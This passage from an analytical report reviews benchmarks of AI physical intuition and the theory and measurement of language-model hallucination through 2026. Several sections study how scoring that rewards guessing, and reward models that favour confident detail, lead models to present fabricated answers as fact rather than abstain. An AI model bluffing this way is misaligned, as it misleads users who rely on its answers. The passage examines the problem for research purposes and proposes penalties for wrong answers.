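| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answers in words | 56.39% | 55.63% | 56.10% |
| GPT-4o | Answers in words | – | 53.75% | 53.19% |

The models' main-set scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran the models on the held-out set once. A model guessing independently on each of the 344 held-out videos would score between about 45% and 55% in 19 cases out of 20. The best model scored 56.40%, barely outside that range.

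The results on the older benchmark are the best evidence for LeCun's view. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time without any training for the task, whereas the vision-language models were not far above guessing. VideoMAEv2, which scored only 59%, is a closer comparison because it also learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, but it predicted pixels instead of vectors.

There are two reasons to discount the difference between V-JEPA and the vision-language models. First, they took different tests. The researchers asked the vision-language models in words whether a single video was plausible. For V-JEPA, they measured how far its predictions were from what happened next, and checked whether the error was larger for an impossible video than for a nearly identical possible one. Comparing two such videos is easier than judging one alone. Second, V-JEPA 2 did 11 points worse than its predecessor,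 which is hard to explain if predicting vectors reliably leads to an understanding of physics.

On IntPhys 2 the advantage nearly disappears. V-JEPA 2 has the highest score on both sets, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is less than two points behind on the main set and almost level on the held-out one. Bordes and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to limited memory, since objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests and the predictive models typically take in only 16 to 32 frames at a time. Most vision-language models did worse when given more frames, so they too had trouble with longer videos.

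LeCun could fairly say that early versions of JEPA lack the memory and layered planning his design calls for. Defenders of vision-language models could reply that those models were early versions too. Bordes and colleagues conclude that the field needs new architectures and training methods. Their results show that the models of 2025 lacked something, but not that JEPA supplies it.

These scores also predate the frontier models of 2026. Meta's physical reasoning *Leaderboard* accepts new submissions on the held-out set and is the only way for developers to check their answers on it. It also covers two related benchmarks. MVPBench pairs almost identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, and CausalVQA contains questions about the likely results of actions in real-world scenes. Good results on all three would be much more convincing than a good result on IntPhys 2 alone,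 because the older IntPhys shows how misleading a high score on simple scenes can be.

### What video generators learn

The video generator Cosmos is some evidence against LeCun's claim. Bordes and colleagues class it with the systems that predict pixels, although it works through a compressed form of the image. On the older benchmark it scored 85.42%, only two points below V-JEPA 2. So a system trained to produce realistic video learned something about permanence and solidity, at least in simple scenes, which would be surprising if predicting every visible detail were a dead end.

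A video generator can produce realistic video without having learned the physics behind it. A generator trained on thousands of clips of falling glasses may reproduce the typical pattern but fail on an unusual case. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) tests for this with the Physics-IQ benchmark, which gives a generator the start of a filmed event, such as a chain of falling dominoes, and compares its continuation with the real footage. The generators handled some scenarios correctly, but their understanding of physics was severely limited, and those that produced more realistic video were not reliably better at it.

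Partial success of this kind fits both views, since it may be the start of steady improvement or may show how far imitation can go before it stops helping. Motamed writes that "the jury is still out" on whether scaling without interaction can be enough. Even a correct continuation may not settle the question. Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Thinking with Video Towards Law-Grounded Physical Intelligence*, object that most tests check only whether the output is plausible, not whether the model followed a physical law to produce it.

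Vision-language models have a related weakness. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked them numerical questions about the physics in more than 3,300 video-text pairs. The models often gave plausible but wrong answers, and relied more on memorised knowledge than on the video. This resembles the misread speech bubble in *HumanSightBench* and supports the part of LeCun's argument about language models. A model that relies on what is usually true will do well on ordinary scenes but badly on IntPhys 2, where half of the events never happen in real life.

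### What would prove each view wrong

The claim in *Scaling and Beyond* would be wrong if a model reached human scores on spatial tests through scale alone, without extra spatial data or changes to its architecture or training objective. The paper gives no score or date that would count against the claim. A commercial model's success wouldn't settle the question, because its developer may have added spatial examples. Researchers could settle it with an open experiment in which they train the same model at several sizes on the same ordinary mix of data and check whether its spatial scores approach the human level.

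Lee comes closer to a testable claim because he names a level of performance and has repeated his tests over time. If a model with today's architecture became superhuman at geometric puzzles, his suspicion that architecture was the obstacle would be wrong. But he wrote only that innovations "may" be needed, so even fast progress could never quite contradict him, although slow progress could strengthen his suspicion.

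In a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, Marcus listed ten tasks that he doubts AI will master by the end of 2027. They include writing biographies of ordinary people without obvious hallucinations and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. These tasks clearly test whether hallucination persists, but not what causes it. A system could pass by looking everything up, and Marcus could then reasonably say that the lookup was the symbolic part he had been asking for. To refute the argument about storage, a model would have to answer most factual questions correctly and abstain on nearly all the rest, using only the knowledge in its parameters.

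LeCun makes two claims that could fail separately. The first is that language models can't solve these problems. IntPhys 2 is a natural test of this claim, using the 85% pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set. A model that learned by predicting tokens and passed that mark on the held-out videos would be strong evidence against him on physical intuition. But current models also learn from images and sometimes from video, so he could reply that such a model was no longer just a language model. His 2022 paper proposes a design but sets no benchmark score that would settle the question. His prediction would be much more precise if he said in advance whether predicting tokens drawn from video counts as the old approach or the new one.

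The second claim is that predicting vectors works better. A fair test would train a JEPA and a video generator of the same size on the same videos, give both enough memory to keep track of hidden objects, and score them the same way. If the generator did as well or better on IntPhys 2, there would be little reason to prefer JEPA for physical intuition. The 2025 scores aren't enough to tell which approach is better, because the systems differed in size and training data as well as in what they predicted, and all of them scored close to chance.

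## Why language models hallucinate, and whether they must

Marcus traces hallucination to the way neural networks store facts. Kalai and colleagues trace it to training and testing. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors, and that later training fails to remove them because the field's main tests reward guessing. They prove a theorem for the first claim, but the second is an argument about incentives, so it depends on how developers behave.

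### From judging statements to writing them

Judging whether a statement is true seems easier than writing a true one. Kalai and colleagues make this comparison precise with a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify these statements, because it assigns each one a probability. Statements with a probability above a threshold are classified as valid, and the rest as errors.

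A model that does badly on this test will usually write falsehoods too. For any model,

G ≥ 2M − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- G is the generative error rate, the probability that the model produces a false statement.
- M is the misclassification rate, the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the model puts in the wrong class.
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number of plausible errors. The threshold for accepting a statement is 1/|E|.
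- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total probability of those statements in the language it learned from.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the whole. If the model accepts an error, it has given it a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. Rejected valid statements matter because a well-calibrated model gives its low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/|E|, so if there are few of them, very little of that total can go to valid statements and the rest goes to errors.

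Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is rejected. That is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the true one, which gives M = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives G ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

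Now suppose that the model always says "I don't know", although its training text always gives the date. The model puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs in that text, so δ is 1 and the lower bound drops below zero. The model can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem because it no longer imitates its training text.

Pretraining works against this escape. The less probability a model gave to the text that came next, the more heavily pretraining penalises it. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements together would reduce the penalty, so training tends to make that adjustment. The same bound applies to any architecture that learns to match the distribution of ordinary text, not just the transformer.

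### Why facts that appear once matter

A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. They expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once.

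The singletons give an estimate of how much the model hasn't seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collection are the only specimens of their species, then about a fifth of the next butterflies caught will belong to species new to the collection. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday examples are singletons, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the training data, and a calibrated model will supply dates for them anyway.

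The full bound subtracts δ and two other corrections from the singleton rate. For birthdays, one correction is 2/364, about half a percentage point, and the other is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the second correction is also about half a point, so if δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, it is nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. The singleton rate is therefore a good approximation of the bound only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound isn't far below what is achievable.

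The theory fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, since both appear many times in the training text. It fits references to books and articles less well. Publications usually appear on several web pages and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) come close to Marcus's view. They suggest that the network may represent such facts poorly, and note that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable.

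"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains the miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" in a similar way. DeepSeek-V3 processes the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out before answering and counts reliably.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, it doesn't do so reliably because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero.

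Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. The first model abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, but also makes 30 false statements. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy will rank the second model higher.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The company's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may lead a grader to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

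*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another incentive to hallucinate, which arises during training. In training on human feedback, a separate model predicts which answers people will prefer. If that model scores long, confident answers above accurate ones, the language model learns to produce detailed fabrications.

These are good reasons to expect guessing, but they don't establish how much of it the benchmarks cause. A benchmark score changes a model only if developers select or train for it, and they can choose to prioritize other goals. The Claude models of mid-2025 refused a large share of factual questions even though Anthropic faced the same leaderboards as other developers. Three of the four researchers behind the theory were at OpenAI, and an explanation based on shared benchmarks puts less of the blame on each company's choices.

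### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, as part of the question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and then making that the best policy. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*)*k*

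Answering should break even with abstaining when the model's confidence is exactly *t*. Setting the expression to zero at *c* = *t* gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.) A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the earlier example still scores 60, while the bold one falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

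Exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for decades. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, because if it is hidden, its size determines whether a model that often declines to answer outscores one that usually guesses. They also want to build the penalties into the benchmarks developers already compete on, since separate hallucination tests attract less attention.

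In early 2026 they tried this on four leading models, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention a penalty. The error shares are calculated from the published accuracies and scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

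| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard prevented many errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

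Stating the rule also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Stating the right incentive in the prompt is therefore not sufficient for a model that misjudges its chances of answering correctly. The experiment didn't test whether training with such penalties would correct this.

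### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two well-known papers have titles that seem to rule out any complete solution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is the earlier one, and the 2025 theorem builds on it. It analyzes a model that learns from independent documents, each containing at most one arbitrary fact and no falsehoods, and then writes without a prompt. It also assumes that no unseen fact is far more likely to come up than the others, and that there are many more possible falsehoods than facts. Under these conditions, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

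One of their examples is a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because that word is likely to come next. But a model that uses the same method to write whole sentences like this will make up what people ate. If half of all posts about lunch occur only once in the training data, about half of the lunches the model reports will be fictional.

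The theorem depends on an unusual sense of "calibrated". Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in natural text, whereas the word usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever it is asked for an obscure birthday isn't calibrated in their sense, but its confidence can still match its accuracy. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that avoids hallucination and has accurate confidence. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

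Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim. They treat a language model as a computer program that returns an output for every input, and they suppose that each question has one correct answer, given by a function that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however much it has trained, it disagrees with that function on at least one question. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

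1. List all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on.
2. List all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Define the correct answer to *s*₀ as something other than what *h*₀ answers, the correct answer to *s*₁ as something other than what *h*₁ answers, and continue down the list.

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question, and a variation makes each wrong about infinitely many. The result holds for any architecture, any training method and any amount of data, as long as the model learns about the truth only from examples of questions and answers.

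The proof is sound, but its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that they must fail on birthdays, court cases or anything else that people ask about. Infinitely many errors can also be harmless in practice. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would make infinitely many errors without any user ever seeing one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in reply to Xu and colleagues. Their theorem also doesn't help us choose between today's models and a new design, because it would apply equally to any other program that learned only from examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover a model with access to an external source of knowledge.

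Xu and colleagues identify some concrete limits. A model whose running time grows only moderately with the length of the question can't list every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, because the number of strings doubles with each added letter. But the model could say that the task is too long.

The main reply to all these results is that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and stored answers to a fixed set of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues' formal definition would count even "I don't know" as a mismatch with the correct answer, but they too accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

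Such a system would be nearly useless as a general assistant, and so would a model that abstained on everything. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or be unable to produce some valid ones. A model that is never wrong must therefore give up some coverage, and how much depends on how well it can identify its doubtful answers.

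### Errors that the incentives don't explain

The incentive account best explains errors that are guesses. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave are a typical case. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation, in which a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question and gives arbitrary or inconsistent answers when asked again. A scoring rule that penalises errors discourages such guesses.

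A confidence threshold does not prevent errors about which the model is confident. If the training text repeats a popular myth, a model may be 95% sure of it, and following the 75% rule will then lead it to give a wrong answer. The safeguard experiment gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, but only a third of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases the model gave the same wrong answer twice, or judged its two answers consistent. Some of these may be guesses that happened to agree, but many are probably confident errors, which need better data, better recall or an outside source to correct.

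Long answers are also harder to score. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims and a model's confidence in each is 95%. Every claim passes the 75% threshold, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is only 36%. Kalai and colleagues can fit this case into their theory by counting an answer with any falsehood as an error, but they recognise that degrees of error would be more natural. A useful scoring rule would have to score each claim separately and set a penalty for omissions. The incentive to bluff remains, because the graders are often language models, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

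Neither incentives nor missing knowledge explains why a model would misreport a document the user has supplied, since the correct information is in the document. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason for such errors, because a system that can check its answer against the document could filter them out. Incentives do matter when the document doesn't contain the answer, since a grader that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. The same applies when a web search finds nothing conclusive.

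### Do models have a signal of their own ignorance?

A penalty can teach a model to abstain at the right times only if something inside the model distinguishes knowledge from guesswork. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for such a signal in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (*The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, 2026). They used three sets of questions, each of which includes some that can't be answered. In the first set, these questions have no definitive answer; in the second, the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer; and in the third, one of several required documents is missing.

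Nguyen and colleagues looked at the scores a model gives to possible tokens just before it writes its first word. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer. The sign of this difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

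In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was lower for the unanswerable question 81% of the time on average. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions. The models answered even though they had some information that an answer wasn't available.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and to each of the blocks that then process the result. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing every gate open and then while pushing every gate closed. The gates that did not follow the push identified the parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak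 to reverse the decision. Amplifying the first group almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the second even a thousandfold left some unsupported answers.

They then trained a small separate network to use the activity of these parts to predict whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference. The share of answerable questions on which it wrongly abstained fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two new sets of questions, and with two larger models added, it still did better in all 24 combinations, by 6.9 points on average. HaMI, an earlier detector that draws more broadly on a model's activity, averaged about 79% on the original questions, so most of the gain doesn't depend on finding this particular circuit.

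The study shows that models contain a usable signal that a question can't be answered, which isn't quite the same as a signal of their own ignorance. A model may recognize a question about the unknowable future, or one with a missing document, from its content. Adam Kalai's birthday, by contrast, is an answerable question to which a particular model happens not to know the answer. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions.

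The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini are closer to what we need, because all of those questions have answers. By default, the model answered 36.8% of them and was right on 43% of those. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered 98.5%, but the share of all questions it got right rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. That means only about 9% of the additional answers were right, whereas about 43% would have been if the model had been abstaining at random. So GPT-5-mini does have an internal signal of which questions it is likely to get wrong, and it uses that signal when it abstains. The signal is far from perfect, since more than half of the answers it gave by default were wrong.

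### How large an advance each part needs

Incentives explain the guesses a model makes despite some internal sign that they may be wrong. Correcting these incentives requires a different scoring formula, in benchmarks and probably also in the rewards used for training. A new reward technically changes the training objective, but giving wrong answers a penalty instead of a zero is about as small as such a change can be. Getting developers to adopt the penalty may be harder, because a developer who does so alone will look worse on every leaderboard that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

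Models need to guess because they lack some knowledge. More training data will help with facts that someone has written down, and search will help with some of the rest. Both are incremental engineering, but no architecture can work out an unpublished birthday. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, however capable models become, but that models can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. This requires a better signal of when a model lacks the answer. The safeguard of asking twice gives some reason for optimism. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's errors to 9% of all questions, not far from the 5% pass mark in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, while the model still answered 61% correctly.

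The theory does not settle how large an advance is needed to stop models from getting well-documented facts wrong or confidently repeating falsehoods. Letter counting was a similar problem until reasoning models handled it, and those models were a standard breakthrough by Khoja and Hiscott's criteria. Larger models and routine lookup may be enough to prevent invented references, or models may need a new kind of memory, as Marcus thinks. Kalai and Vempala allow that different architectures and learning algorithms may reduce errors of this kind, but neither their theorem nor the later ones show that developers will need them.

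## How far hallucination has fallen since 2025

On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. The fall could reflect better knowledge, more caution or both.

### What the benchmark measures

The testing company Artificial Analysis built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to penalise guessing (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer that, in principle, only an expert would know. One answer, for example, is the heating value of coal coke in million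 Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

The model has no search engine or other tools. The prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in these groups, the two main scores are

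net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% sure. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which in November 2025 would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested.

### A year of scores

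All but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones when the benchmark launched (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The table shows the leading models at launch and at three later dates.

| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 28% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4, 39% |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
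| September 2026 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

The first row predates Gemini 3 Pro, which came out days later with a net score of 13 and an accuracy of 53%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The launch post gives Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate as both 28% and 26%, and the paper gives 26%.

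The last row uses a different set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, left out saturated questions, and most models score lower as a result, so its net scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The hallucination rate should be less affected because it doesn't count correct answers. Removing questions that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate. Removing such questions can't be the only change, though, because Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46 between September and November.

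Artificial Analysis measured September's record-low hallucination rate, 1%, in a model with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. To score that low, the model must abstain on almost everything it doesn't know, so even a model that knows very little can have a low hallucination rate.

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still get fewer than half of all questions wrong. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but Artificial Analysis put the model's accuracy at 54%, so it got about 42% of all questions wrong.

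### Separating knowledge from restraint

Each model's published net score is the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, we know the net score *N* (0.54 as a fraction) and the hallucination rate *H* (0.11), but not the accuracy *A*. The share of wrong answers is *H*(1 − *A*), so

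*N* = *A* − *H*(1 − *A*)

which gives

*A* = (*N* + *H*) / (1 + *H*) = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.59

Carbon therefore got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. April's net scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and the accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro is from March. The last column shows right answers as a share of all right and wrong answers.

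| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (November 2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring 2026) | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
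| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% | 93% |

Google's models improved mostly by giving fewer wrong answers, and Anthropic's mostly by giving more right ones. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, right answers rose by only 6 points while wrong ones fell by 36, although the harder question set probably hides some of the growth in knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 32 points and wrong ones fell by 9, but the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 69%. Fable leaves fewer questions unanswered than Opus did and is more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. It still makes fewer errors overall because it knows much more.

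Carbon must be much better at telling which of its answers are doubtful, because more caution alone can't explain its result. If Gemini 3 Pro had cut its wrong answers from 41% to 5% by abstaining at random, it would have kept only about an eighth of its answers, and its right answers would have fallen from 53% to about 6%. Carbon got 59% right. In 2025, even the most cautious models could not identify their doubtful answers this well. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, but most of the answers it gave were wrong.

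Carbon's result is evidence against Marcus's argument about memory. It would be very hard to achieve without tools if a network that stores facts in shared parameters could not learn to detect which facts it lacks. One benchmark with short answers doesn't refute him, and Carbon still failed to answer more than a third of the questions. But models evidently present wrong answers as fact much less often than they did in 2025.

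### Which model is more reliable

Whether Fable or Carbon is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half (9/17) as much harm as a right answer does good. Kalai and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of 3 per wrong answer for a 75% confidence threshold. With that penalty, Fable scores 2 and Carbon scores 44.

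Fable suits a specialist who wants a lead and will check it anyway. Carbon is better for someone who can't judge the answer, or for a company that feeds answers into an automated process. It is also better for anyone who can look up what the model doesn't know, because an abstention, unlike a confident error, shows them where to look.

Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score is no higher than 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most 48%, and it answers between 2% and 4% of all questions wrongly. Per 100 questions, Argon gives at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and at most two or three fewer wrong ones. Although Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, it is therefore the wrong choice for many users who care about hallucination, because the trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about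 four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers' own figures mostly show that hallucination has fallen, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so the results don't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use.

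OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a fall from 12.2% to 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark appears to measure how often a model misdescribes its own capabilities. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this, which matches the ratio of the two figures. Claiming to have a tool that doesn't exist is a kind of hallucination, but a model could stop doing it and still invent facts such as birthdays, so the result is probably not independent support for the fall in factual errors.

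Some of Anthropic's newer models hallucinate less than earlier ones, and others hallucinate more. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, gave wrong answers a quarter as often as its predecessor because it abstained when uncertain, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Shipped With Honesty Improvements and Mid-Conversation System Messages* (2026). Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5. But Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that it gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Claude Opus 5 is more prone to hallucination than the earlier Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

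Soon after releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model was more factual than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, had risen from 54.5% to 72.1%. On AA-Omniscience, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. The two results are consistent, because Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly but was just as likely to guess rather than abstain when it lacked the answer.

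None of these statements identifies a change in training that reduced factual hallucination. OpenAI describes Astra's training only in general terms, such as better alignment through changes to the pretraining data and to how it grades answers in reinforcement learning. It adds that the factual gains were largest when the model spent little time reasoning, so longer reasoning can't be the main explanation. When Mashable asked Google why its Gemini system cards contained no hallucination data, a spokesperson replied that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, the model with the highest net score.

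We can't apply the narrow test for incremental engineering without a published recipe. The best indirect evidence comes from comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released three months later. Their accuracy was almost identical in March 2026, at 56% and 55%, but the hallucination rate fell from 88% to about 49%. A new architecture or a much larger training run would probably have changed how much the model knew, so the most likely explanation is an adjustment in post-training.

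Abstention has also risen and fallen from one Claude model to the next, which we would not expect if it required a rare discovery. It looks more like a setting that developers trade off against other goals. The jump from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Carbon is harder to explain this way, because Carbon is also much better at choosing when to abstain. Known methods may account for the jump, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they do.

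### Invented terms and false premises

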